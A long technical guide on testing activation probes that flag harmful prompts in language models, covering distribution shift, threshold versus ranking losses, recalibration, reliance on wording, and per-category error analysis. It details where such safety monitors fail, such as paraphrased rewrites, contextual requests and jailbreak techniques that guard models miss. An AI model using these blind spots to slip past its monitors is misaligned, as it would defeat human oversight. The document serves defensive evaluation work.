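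Training the second probe requires labels for the new dataset, and anyone with those labels can calculate the first probe's AUROC directly. The similarity is therefore more useful for explaining a drop in AUROC than for predicting one. A correlation near zero means the first probe's direction is unrelated to the one that separates the new classes, and a negative correlation means the first probe ranks those classes backwards. One of the truthfulness probes did this, with an AUROC of about 0.28 on other datasets. Its training data came from a model told to act like a dishonest person, so true statements were labelled as lies.

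### Split the loss into ranking and threshold

A probe can lose recall because it ranks prompts worse or because its threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and let d′ be the distance between the two class averages in units of that spread. Then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The √2 is there because AUROC depends on the difference between two random scores, and this difference varies √2 times as much as a single score.

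The table shows an invented probe with a threshold of 0 and scores that have a spread of 1 in each class. The last column shows recall after moving the threshold to restore the original false-positive rate of 16%.

| Data | Average harmful score | Average benign score | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training datasets, unseen prompts | 1 | −1 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
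| New dataset A | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0.92 | 31% | 0.6% | 84% |
| New dataset B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.76 | 69% | 31% | 50% |

At the old threshold, the probe does worse on dataset A than on B, but only because every score in A dropped by 1.5. Lowering the threshold by 1.5 restores the original recall. In B, the scores for harmful and harmless examples have moved closer together, so no threshold can restore the original performance.

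To split the loss on real data:

1. Measure recall and the false-positive rate on unseen prompts from the training datasets.
2. Measure both on the new dataset with the same threshold.
3. Move the threshold until the false-positive rate on the new dataset matches the one from step 1, then measure recall again.

Recall in step 1 minus recall in step 3 is the loss from worse ranking. Recall in step 3 minus recall in step 2 is the effect of the misplaced threshold. This effect can be negative if the old threshold is now too low, as in B, where the extra recall comes with more false alarms.

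AUROC alone isn't enough to make this split. David and colleagues added an average of about three ordinary typing errors to each prompt. Their single-token probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Moving the threshold could not restore the original recall at that false-positive rate, because the typos had damaged the ranking among the highest-scoring prompts, which has little effect on AUROC.

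### A threshold from XSTest applied to OR-Bench

Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest and set the threshold at which they caught 90% of its unsafe prompts. At the same threshold, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. They also ranked OR-Bench prompts less accurately, so the threshold wasn't the only problem.

The published AUROCs allow a rough split if we assume that safe and unsafe prompts have normally distributed scores with equal spread. Catching 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts would then mean flagging 20% to 33% of the safe ones, depending on the model. The fourth column estimates recall on OR-Bench with the threshold reset to give the same false-positive rate.

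| Base model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Estimated recall after reset | Recall at the XSTest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.894 | 0.747 | 68% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.889 | 0.669 | 57% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.891 | 0.702 | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.934 | 0.840 | 71% | 34% |

Worse ranking alone would lower recall from 90% to between 57% and 71%. The threshold, which is too high, accounts for the rest of the drop. That is more than half of the drop for every model, though only slightly more for Llama. The high threshold also reduces false alarms, so a tester can recover some of the lost recall by lowering it and accepting more false alarms.

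Some of the threshold problem probably comes from XSTest itself. The probes' default threshold of 0 catches 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, so the XSTest threshold must be well above 0. But a probe with an AUROC of about 0.9 on unseen prompts would normally need a threshold below 0 to catch 90% of the unsafe ones. Tsatsos doesn't say which scores the threshold was based on, but its high value suggests that they came from prompts the probe had trained on, which tend to get more extreme scores than new ones. Setting the threshold on validation prompts avoids this problem.

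The worse ranking depends on the benign prompts. The OR-Bench AUROCs compare toxic prompts with benign ones that sound harmful. Against ordinary instructions, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944. (A text-only baseline also did worse on OR-Bench than on XSTest.)

### How much separation survives

Sim and Park measured how well each method's scores separate safe from unsafe prompts at a given layer:

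S = |average safe score − average unsafe score| / √(variance of safe scores + variance of unsafe scores).

When the two classes' scores have equal spreads, S equals d′/√2. If the scores are also normally distributed and the class means are in the right order, AUROC is Φ(S). Sim and Park averaged S over the last third of the layers, then divided the average on the held-out dataset by the average on the six training datasets. A ratio of 1 means the classes are as well separated on the held-out dataset as in training.

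The average ratio was 0.43 for fitted boundaries and about 1.2 for class means. On the three hard datasets, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 0.31 for fitted boundaries and 0.92 for class means. These ratios greatly exaggerate how much worse fitted boundaries perform on held-out data. On the same three datasets, the separation for fitted boundaries fell from 2.80 in training to 0.85 when held out, while the separation for class means fell from 1.06 to 0.95. The held-out separations correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.80 for fitted boundaries and 0.83 for class means.

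The ratio for fitted boundaries is so low partly because it divides by the separation on the same prompts used to fit the boundary. Overfitting increases that separation, which lowers the ratio even without any distribution shift. Dividing by the separation on unseen prompts from the training datasets would be fairer.

The ratio can exceed 1 even when the probe hasn't improved. The training data mix six datasets whose scores may lie at different levels, which increases the spread within each class, whereas the held-out data come from one dataset. The formula also ignores the sign of the difference, so a probe that ranks every prompt backwards can have a high ratio. The ratio should therefore always be reported with the held-out AUROC.

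### What the share of harmful prompts changes

Precision depends on how common harmful prompts are. If π is the share of harmful prompts, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

A probe with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 0.40/0.425 = 94% on balanced data. If 7% of prompts are harmful, close to the rate in ToxicChat, its precision falls to 0.056/0.1025 = 55%, so almost half of its flags are false alarms.

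The share of harmful prompts in a dataset also affects which threshold looks best. On BIPIA, the threshold with the best F1 in Fomin's results was 0.01, partly because 95% of the prompts are malicious, so flagging everything already gives an F1 of 0.98. A threshold that low would be a poor choice for a monitor.

If only the share of harmful prompts has changed, a tester can correct the probe's probabilities without retraining it. For a logistic regression trained on balanced classes, the tester adds ln(π/(1 − π)) to every logit, where π is the new share of harmful prompts. With 7% harmful prompts, this subtracts 2.59, so an original probability of 50% becomes 7%, and only prompts originally at 93% or more still reach 50%. The correction assumes that the original probabilities were accurate. McKenzie and colleagues' probabilities were mostly too low on their test datasets, even though those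 datasets were balanced.

### Recalibrate with new data

Recalibration adjusts the threshold or the probabilities without changing the probe's weights. The simplest version uses only benign prompts from the new source and sets the threshold so that the probe flags, say, 1% of them. A tester can also correct the probabilities by fitting a logistic regression with the probe's score as its only input. This requires both harmful and benign prompts but estimates only two numbers, a slope and an offset. If the slope is positive, the ranking of the prompts and the AUROC stay the same.

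The prompts used for recalibration can't also be used for testing. One solution is to recalibrate on one half of the new dataset and test on the other, keeping related prompts in the same half. The recalibrated result should appear next to the result at the original threshold, which shows how the probe would perform if it were deployed without data from the new source.

Deployed probes usually have no labels to be tested against at first, but a monitor can still check for changes in their scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes one that compares recent scores with earlier ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the shares of recent and earlier scores below that threshold. After an alarm, the system adjusts its prediction sets, which can contain more than one possible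 label, with the aim of including the correct label as often as intended, but this often failed in the tests.

A change in the scores doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose the probe with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 10.25% of new prompts. If those two rates still hold, the share of harmful prompts is

(10.25% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 7%.

But the probe would flag just as many prompts if none were harmful and its false-positive rate had risen to 10.25%. Checking a random sample of flagged prompts would distinguish the two cases, since about 55% would be harmful in the first and none in the second.

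### When the label means something else

A probe can also seem to fail because the new dataset uses a different definition of harm. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula that separates this from changes in the inputs:

change in average error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

Z₀ is the probe's expected error on an input under the old labelling rule, and Z₁ is the same under the new rule. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new inputs. The first part is the effect of changing the inputs while keeping the old rule, and the second is the effect of changing the rule on the new inputs.

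Estimating the second part requires labels under both datasets' definitions for the same kind of input. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that two datasets allow this comparison only for the kinds of input they share. Safety datasets may share few, but a tester can get both labels by relabelling a random sample of the new dataset under the definition used in training.

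Suppose a probe is wrong on 10% of unseen prompts from the training datasets and on 30% of 300 prompts from a new dataset. After people relabel those 300 prompts using the training datasets' definition of harmful, the probe is wrong on 18%. The new inputs account for 8 points of the 20-point increase, and the different labels account for the other 12.

The relabellers should not know the probe's scores or the original labels. It also helps if they relabel some of the training prompts. If they often disagree with those labels too, the training data may have careless labels or an unclear definition, or the relabellers may have misunderstood the definition.

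Checking labels can also rule out an explanation for a low score. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe did poorly on the mental health texts. GPT-4o had labelled these texts with the same instructions as the training data, so the definition was the same. Poor labels are also an unlikely cause, because people agreed with GPT-4o's labels 92% of the time, compared with an average of 87% over the six datasets. The comparison is rough, with 20 texts checked.

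### Diagnosis table

Several causes can be present at once. It makes sense to check the labels first, because a changed definition can look like worse ranking.

| Symptom | Likely kind of shift | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset-identity classifier is nearly perfect, but AUROC, recall and false-positive rate are unchanged | The inputs differ in ways that don't affect the probe | Compare average scores within each class. They should be about the same in both datasets. |
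| AUROC is unchanged, but recall and the false-positive rate both rise or both fall | The inputs differ, and the scores of both classes have moved together | Reset the threshold on benign prompts from the new source. Recall should return. |
| AUROC barely changes, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate stays low after a reset | Worse ranking among the highest scores, or label errors | Read the highest-scoring benign prompts and correct any wrong labels. |
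| AUROC falls towards 0.5 | The inputs differ in a way that brings the classes closer together, or the definition has changed | Relabel a sample. If AUROC stays low, train a new probe on part of the dataset to see whether the activations can separate the classes. |
| AUROC is well below 0.5 | Labels coded the wrong way round, or a direction that has the opposite meaning in the new data | Check the coding, then correlate the probe's scores with those of a probe trained on the new dataset. |
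| Precision or F1 changes, but recall and the false-positive rate don't | A different share of harmful prompts | Calculate the expected precision from the new share. |
| The share of flagged prompts changes and there are no labels | More or fewer harmful prompts, or a shift in the scores | Label a random sample of flagged and unflagged prompts. |
| The error rate falls sharply after relabelling | A different definition of harm | Choose one definition and relabel the whole test set. |

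## Check whether the probe reads harm or wording

A probe can do well on a test by responding to words and phrases that are common in harmful requests. Such a probe misses harmful requests with unfamiliar wording and flags harmless prompts with familiar wording. A tester can check for this in three ways:

- Text-only baseline: train a classifier on the words of the prompts alone, with the same training and test data as the probe, and compare the scores.
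- Harmless rewrites: edit harmful prompts so that they keep their form but lose the harm, and count how many the probe still flags.
- Harmful-sounding benign prompts: count how many prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" the probe flags.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used all three and concluded that probes learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. Their results are good evidence of this for the probes they trained, but the training data was so narrow that the conclusion may not hold for probes in general.

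### Probes trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca

Wang and colleagues trained probes on the chat models Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They took harmful prompts from BeaverTails' evaluation questions and benign ones from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, using at most 500 from each. Each probe was a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, as logistic regression does, but places it to leave the widest possible gap between them. Its input was the last token's activation at the last layer.

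| Test prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the training datasets | More than 98% correct |
| HarmBench | 10.5% to 30.5% flagged |
| AdvBench | 34% to 43% flagged |
| Harmless rewrites of harmful prompts | 8% to 37% passed as harmless |
| Safe prompts from XSTest | 40% to 80% flagged |

The rewrites came from a language model told to replace dangerous terms with harmless ones that look or sound similar, such as "book" for "bomb", and to keep the sentence structure. The probes still flagged most of these prompts. But after a language model paraphrased the rewrites, the probes no longer flagged most of them. On Gemma, the unflagged share rose from less than a third to 83%.

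The text-only baseline was a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only word frequencies in each class. It was almost as accurate as the probes on new prompts from the training datasets.

Changing the layer didn't help much. Recall on AdvBench was 23% to 33% at the first layer and 32% to 46% at a middle one. Logistic regression and a small neural network also flagged most of the harmless rewrites. Probes on base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, caught 33% to 47% of AdvBench. (Wang and colleagues say that chat models do slightly better than base models, but their figures show this only for Gemma.)

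They conclude that learning surface patterns is inherent to probing. However, the comparisons of layers and of base and chat models all used the same two training datasets, so we can't tell from them whether the weakness lies in probes or in the data.

### A shortcut in the training data

BeaverTails prompts are mostly questions, while Alpaca prompts are mostly instructions, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe could separate the two quite well by labelling questions as harmful and instructions as harmless.

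This rule is a guess, but it fits the results. HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, so a probe that followed the rule would miss most of their harmful requests. XSTest's safe prompts are mostly questions, so the probe would flag most of them. It would also flag the harmless rewrites, because they keep the form of the original prompts.

More varied training data makes this rule less useful. Fomin's probe used the same Llama model and layer as Wang and colleagues' probe, but was trained on 16 datasets instead of two. It caught 91% of AdvBench, compared with 42% for theirs. Part of the improvement came from similar requests in HarmBench, so variety alone may not be enough.

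### Low recall and poor ranking

HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so the low recall could come from a threshold that is too high for this dataset, poor ranking, or both. Suppose scores for harmful and benign prompts are normally distributed with the same spread, and AUROC is 0.81. A threshold that flags only 2% of benign prompts then gives a recall of about 20%. That is within the range Wang and colleagues found on HarmBench, even though this hypothetical probe ranks prompts fairly well.

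Other probes have had low recall on HarmBench despite a fairly high AUROC. *Prompted to Discriminate* reports AUROCs of 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.85 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Qwen3.5-9B, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate was only 24%, 17% and 31%, respectively. These probes had more varied training data than Wang and colleagues' probes, and the benign pool consisted of ordinary chat and instructions, so we can't infer the AUROC of Wang and colleagues' probes from these results.

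Their XSTest results suggest that the threshold is not the only problem. At the most favourable figures, a probe with both rates at one threshold would flag 40% of safe XSTest prompts but only 30.5% of harmful HarmBench prompts. Under the same normal-distribution assumption, its AUROC for HarmBench against safe XSTest prompts would be about 0.43, which is worse than chance. Lowering the threshold would catch more of HarmBench but also flag more of XSTest's safe prompts.

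The same probe might still rank HarmBench prompts above ordinary benign ones, so anyone repeating the experiment needs both kinds of benign prompt.

### What a text-only baseline can show

A common baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF values, which give rare words more weight than common ones. In its simplest form, the value of a word in a prompt is

number of times the word occurs × ln(N/n),

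where N is the number of training prompts and n is how many of them contain the word. With 450 prompts, a word that occurs in 300 of them gets 0.41 per occurrence, and a word that occurs in five gets 4.50. The classifier then learns one weight per word.

Such baselines can be very strong. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for a TF-IDF classifier on toxicity and jailbreak data. But performance depends on the amount of training data. On toxicity, AUROC was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.836 with 500. A comparison is only fair if the baseline gets every training example that the probe gets.

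If the baseline matches the probe, that doesn't prove the probe relies on words, because when words alone classify 99% of test prompts correctly, a keyword detector and a perfect detector of harm get almost the same score. Naive Bayes's high score on BeaverTails and Alpaca shows that this pair of datasets is easy to classify, but we need other tests to find out what the probe learned.

XSTest is better for comparing probes with text-only classifiers because its safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained both on some types of XSTest prompt and tested them on others. Each safe type was in the same split as its unsafe counterpart, so no classifier could learn the test prompts' alarming words from matching examples in the training data.

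The best text-only classifier used sequences of three to five characters and had an AUROC of 0.728. Single words gave 0.679, and adding pairs of adjacent words raised this only to 0.680. Prompt length alone averaged 0.508 but ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 across the test groups, so it can be a useful shortcut for some kinds of prompt and misleading for others.

The table shows how much higher the probes' AUROC was than that of the best text-only classifier. For OR-Bench, Tsatsos trained both on all of XSTest.

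| Base model | Advantage on XSTest | Advantage on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On XSTest, every probe beat the baseline on all eight groups of prompts. On OR-Bench, which other researchers built differently, three of the four probes lost some or most of their advantage. For Llama, the confidence intervals of the probe and the baseline overlap.

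A probe that clearly outperforms a TF-IDF classifier may still be detecting alarming vocabulary rather than harm. A TF-IDF classifier trained on 450 prompts has no information about words missing from those prompts. A language model has already learned that "murder" and "kill" are related, so a probe could use this to recognise alarming words absent from its own training prompts. A stricter baseline would be a classifier trained on embeddings from a separate text model, which also contain information about related words.

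### Harmless rewrites need a control

Wang and colleagues' rewrites remove the dangerous words, so a probe that depended only on those words would pass them. That the probes still flagged most of them is evidence that phrasing matters. It is harder to say what the paraphrases show. Here are the results for Gemma, as shares of prompts flagged:

| | Original phrasing | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | About 99% | Not tested |
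| Harmless rewrite | 70% to 77% | 17% |

Wang and colleagues did not paraphrase the original harmful requests. If the probe flagged 95% of such paraphrases, it could detect harm without the misleading phrasing. If it flagged only 20%, paraphrasing would make almost any prompt look harmless to the probe, and its high accuracy on paraphrased rewrites would not be evidence that it detects harm. The second result is possible because a language model also wrote the Alpaca instructions, so a language model's paraphrases may resemble the benign training data.

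Word substitution can also produce odd prompts. One example in the instructions changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes", which isn't normal English. A probe may misclassify such a prompt because it is strange.

More natural rewrites keep the topic but make the purpose legitimate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model, generates training pairs this way and keeps the alarming vocabulary in the harmless version where possible. For example, "How can I release chlorine gas in a cinema?" could become "How can I detect chlorine gas in a cinema?"

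These pairs can be used for testing too:

1. Take about 200 harmful prompts from a held-out dataset.
2. Write a harmless counterpart to each, with the same topic and sentence form and as many of the same words as possible.
3. Paraphrase both prompts in each pair.
4. Have people label all four versions without knowing which were meant to be harmful, and drop any that are unclear or unnatural.
5. Measure the share flagged in each of the four groups, and how often the harmful prompt in a pair scores higher than its counterpart.

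Comparing scores within each pair needs no threshold, and chance is 50%. Unlike ordinary AUROC, it also controls for topic. If the harmful prompt scores higher in 70% of 200 pairs, the margin of error is about ±6 points, so the probe is clearly better than chance but still often ranks pairs wrongly.

### Benign prompts that sound harmful

OR-Bench's benign prompts sound harmful, but the benchmark's moderation process classified them as safe. Tsatsos compared how often the probes, at their default threshold, flagged these prompts, toxic prompts and ordinary Alpaca instructions.

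| Base model | Ordinary instructions | Harmful-sounding benign prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3% | 29% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 42% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 29% | 81% |

For Llama, the share of prompts flagged rises by 34 points from ordinary prompts to benign prompts that sound harmful, and by another 24 points from those to toxic prompts. Sounding harmful therefore affects this probe more than being harmful does. The opposite is true for Qwen2.5-32B, where the increases are 29 and 52 points. This division is rough because toxic prompts may also sound worse than the benign ones. Some apparent false alarms may also be correct, since the labels come from automated moderation rather than an independent check.

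Tsatsos applied the same probes to successor models that DeepSeek had trained on another model's reasoning, and the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts. Testers should therefore repeat this check whenever the underlying model changes, even if AUROC stays about the same.

False alarms of this kind also occur in longer exchanges. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that flagged a discussion of game strategy as harmful intent because of its vocabulary.

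Much lower error rates on XSTest are possible. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that Arbiter, a guard model, flagged only 4.8% of the safe prompts, although XSTest was not in its training data. Sim and Park's single-layer probes also ranked the prompts well, with an average AUROC of 0.975 when XSTest was held out. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms at a threshold chosen in advance, but this result does show that using activations doesn't inevitably lead to the 40% to 80% error rates in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

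### Fomin's retention score

The checks so far compare a probe's outputs on different prompts. Fomin also examined a probe trained on sparse-autoencoder features to find which features' usefulness depends on a particular dataset.

Fomin first trained the probe on all the datasets, then trained it again with each dataset left out. The retention score of a feature is

lowest value of (weight with one dataset left out / weight with all datasets).

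Suppose a feature's weight is 2.0 with all datasets, 1.8 without Enron and 0.06 without Jayavibhav. If no other omission has a larger effect, its retention is 0.06/2.0 = 3%. One feature in Fomin's Llama probe had 3% retention without Jayavibhav. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 50%.

The table shows the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe.

| | Active about equally often on malicious and benign prompts | Active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts |
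|---|---|---|
| Retention below 50% | 8 | 6 |
| Higher retention | 13 | 23 |

That makes 14 shortcuts, or 28%, compared with 44% on Gemma-3-27B. Someone who checked only how often the shortcuts are active in each class would mistake the six in the right-hand column for good signs of malice.

These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, 14% of features count as shortcuts if retention must be below 30%, and 56% do if it must be below 70%. The share also rises as more features are included, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200.

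A low retention score doesn't necessarily mean that a feature responds to wording. Mosscap, which contains almost all the password-extraction attempts, accounts for six of the Llama shortcuts. A feature that detects such attempts could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out, because it would do little to help the probe classify the remaining data. Conversely, a feature that responds to a harmless phrase would have high retention if that phrase were common in malicious prompts across all the datasets.

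Removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe hardly changed its average held-out AUROC, which went from 0.867 to 0.866 over the datasets with both classes. AUROC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Removing the 22 shortcuts from the Gemma probe improved the overall held-out result by only 0.7 points. Fomin suggests that other features contain much of the same information, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between in-distribution and held-out scores.

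The retention score may be more useful for explaining individual decisions. A feature's contribution to a prompt's score is its activation times its weight, and Fomin multiplies this by the feature's retention to rank features that depend on one dataset lower. This changed the list of the 20 most important features for 98% of 1,000 prompts, but nobody has yet tested whether people find the new explanations more helpful.

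### What each side can claim

Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that a probe with more than 98% accuracy on familiar datasets may depend heavily on wording. They have not shown that all probes do, because they didn't repeat the experiment with training data in which harmful and harmless prompts have the same form.

They also argue that the language models understand harm even though the probes don't use that understanding. When asked directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models were right on 96.5% to 99.8% of HarmBench and AdvBench prompts and on at least 99.8% of benign ones. But the benign prompts were ordinary instructions from Alpaca and Dolly, so a model, like a probe, could do well by recognising alarming words. The harmless rewrites and XSTest would test the models' understanding better.

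In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin reply to part of the criticism. They argue that the gain from adding a classification instruction doesn't come from attack-related words, because the labels "A" and "B" raise AUROC about as much as "malicious" and "benign". This is true of the words in the added instruction, but the probe may still depend on the words in the user's prompt, which are unchanged. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect actual harmfulness.

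In Tsatsos's results, the probes outperform simple word-based classifiers on XSTest, which shows that activations contain information about harm that those classifiers don't capture. The probes' smaller advantage on OR-Bench and their many false alarms show that some of them also respond strongly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

To test this directly, one could train two probes on the same number of prompts. The first would be trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca, and the second on harmful and harmless prompts with matching topics and phrasing. If only the first probe flagged most of the harmless rewrites, the training data would be the main problem. If both did, Wang and colleagues' claim about probes in general would be much better supported.

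## Use category labels and error analysis to find where the probe fails

A probe with 43% recall may miss a little more than half of every kind of harmful request. It may also catch most kinds and miss a few almost completely. To tell these cases apart, a tester looks for failure modes, which are describable kinds of input on which the probe errs more often than it does overall. The search takes seven steps:

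1. Set aside half of the test prompts for step 7, keeping related prompts together.
2. In the other half, count misses and false alarms for each category in each dataset.
3. Rank the categories by the lower end of the interval for their error rate.
4. Have people relabel a mixture of errors and correct predictions without knowing which are which.
5. Read the errors that remain, and group those that no category explains.
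6. Describe each group in words.
7. Test each description on the prompts from step 1.

### Count errors by category and dataset

The threshold must be the same for every category. Suppose a probe misses 3 of 4 harmful prompts about animal abuse and 90 of 200 about fraud. The miss rates are 75% and 45%, but their 95% intervals run from 30% to 95% and from 38% to 52%. Ranking by the lower end puts fraud first, because the evidence of a serious problem is stronger there. The tester can't conclude that the probe handles animal abuse well, only that the category needs more prompts. (With many categories, the intervals also need a correction for multiple comparisons.)

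BeaverTails categories overlap, so one group of difficult prompts can make the probe look weak on both hate speech and discrimination. Scoring the probe separately on prompts that have only one of the two labels shows which category is responsible.

Accuracy can also differ widely between datasets in the same category. Fomin found that it varied more within attack categories than between them, as the gap between AdvBench and HarmBench illustrates. The table therefore needs one row per category and one column per dataset, with the number of prompts in each cell.

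Benign prompts need topic labels too, so that false alarms can be broken down in the same way. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, found that PIGuard and both Prompt Guard models detected under 7% of attacks using two jailbreak techniques. Lakera Guard detected 92% and LLM Guard 52%, but they also flagged 41% to 64% of the benign prompts that used the same techniques, so some of their apparent success may have come from reacting to the technique itself.

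Running a text classifier on the same categories helps the tester interpret a probe's low score on one of them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports F1 for five text classifiers on seven categories. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 scored between 0.68 and 0.78 on its three best categories. On the three weakest categories, none of the five classifiers scored above 0.43, despite large differences in size and design. The paper attributes these low scores more to the category definitions than to the classifiers. If a probe and an unrelated text classifier both fail on a category, the tester should check its labels first, though the category may just be hard.

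### Separate label errors from probe errors

A small share of wrong labels can account for many of a probe's apparent errors. If 7% of the labels in each class are wrong, a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate appears to miss 162 of every 1,000 prompts labelled harmful, but 69 of these are harmless prompts that it correctly left unflagged.

Label errors have a larger effect on false alarms. The same probe flags 72 of every 1,000 prompts labelled benign, but 63 of those 72 are harmful prompts that were mislabelled. Better probes make fewer real errors, so label errors account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

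Careless labelling can push a category to the top of the ranking. Reading the category's errors isn't a reliable check, because a reader who knows that the probe misclassified a prompt may look for reasons to excuse the probe. In a blind relabelling, raters see the prompts the probe got right and wrong in random order, without the original labels or the probe's scores. At least two people judge each prompt using a written definition of harm.

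Suppose a category has 200 prompts labelled harmful, of which the probe catches 140 and misses 60. Its measured recall is 70%. Raters judge 30 prompts from each group and find that 12 of the missed ones and 1 of the caught ones are harmless. Scaling up gives

harmful prompts missed = 60 × 18/30 = 36

harmful prompts caught = 140 × 29/30 ≈ 135

corrected recall = 135 / (135 + 36) = 79%.

Wrong labels therefore explain 9 of the 30 points by which recall fell short of 100%. The sample of caught prompts matters because relabelling only the misses can never lower recall. Harmless prompts that were mislabelled as harmful and flagged by the probe would still count as correct detections.

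### An example: HarmBench by functional category

Fomin's probe caught 171 of HarmBench's 400 text prompts, a recall of 43%. Those prompts include 200 standard, 100 contextual and 100 copyright requests. From the overall figure alone, the probe's recall on standard requests could be anywhere from zero, if all 171 were contextual or copyright requests, to 85.5%, if all 171 were standard.

A table by functional category would settle the matter. The counts below are invented, and both versions add up to 171.

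| Functional category | Prompts | Caught, version A | Recall and interval, version A | Caught, version B | Recall and interval, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | 142 | 71% (64% to 77%) | 86 | 43% (36% to 50%) |
| Contextual | 100 | 24 | 24% (17% to 33%) | 43 | 43% (34% to 53%) |
| Copyright | 100 | 5 | 5% (2% to 11%) | 42 | 42% (33% to 52%) |

In version A, the probe does fairly well on direct requests, and its results on the other two categories need separate explanations. In version B, the probe has a general problem with HarmBench, such as a threshold that is too high.

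Copyright requests, such as asking for a song's lyrics, may look harmless, and raters who define "harmful" in terms of injury or crime would probably label them benign. The probe's misses on them would then reflect a difference in definitions. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) leaves copyright requests out of its safety test because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them.

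The probe may miss contextual requests because so much of their text is harmless. Three versions of the prompts would help to find the cause of the misses:

- the contextual request with its text
- the contextual request alone
- a standard request with an unrelated harmless text of the same length

If the probe catches standard requests but misses them once harmless text is added, length or dilution is a likely cause. If it still catches them, the wording of contextual requests is a better explanation. A contextual request tested without its accompanying text needs a new label, because it may be harmless on its own.

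Splitting the results by both form and topic leaves few prompts in each group. Excluding copyright, HarmBench has six topics and two forms, so the 12 groups average 25 prompts each. At 50% recall, the margin of error for a group of 25 is about ±20 points.

Fomin doesn't publish a breakdown by functional category. The closest published evidence concerns refusals by language models rather than detection by probes. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 language models on 398 HarmBench prompts. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and predicted the rest, measuring the error by log-loss, where lower is better. The best statistical model with a single refusal ability per language model had a log-loss of 0.322. One with separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright requests reached 0.258 with fewer parameters,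 and one with seven abilities, one for each topic, reached 0.255.

Two language models with the same HarmBench score can refuse quite different requests, and a request's form predicts these differences about as well as its topic does. The same may be true of probes, but testing this requires breaking down their results by form and topic.

### Train on one category, test on each of the others

A failing category may lack similar training data, or its labels may be bad. A transfer matrix helps to distinguish these. The tester trains one probe per category and measures each probe's AUROC on every category. Here is an invented example, with training categories in the rows and test categories in the columns:

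| Trained on | Hacking | Weapons and drugs | Abuse of people | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Weapons and drugs | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Abuse of people | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Copyright | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.94 |

The copyright column is low except where the probe trained on copyright requests. The activations contain the information needed to recognise these requests, but a probe trained on the other categories doesn't learn to use it. If even the probe trained on copyright had scored 0.60, the labels, the layer or the type of probe would be the more likely problem.

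Transfer between two categories can be stronger in one direction than in the other. The probe trained on abuse scores 0.80 on hacking, while the one trained on hacking scores 0.70 on abuse. A leave-one-category-out test wouldn't show this difference, because it trains on all the other categories together.

For the matrix to be informative, each category needs the same number of training prompts, and prompts that belong to both the training and the test category must be removed. The benign prompts should match the harmful ones in topic and form. If every probe has the same Alpaca instructions as its benign class, each can learn to separate red-team questions from ordinary instructions, and scores will be high across the whole matrix. For experiments on steering a model's behaviour, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless counterparts for each category of CatQA, a set of harmful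 questions. Similar counterparts would also suit a transfer matrix.

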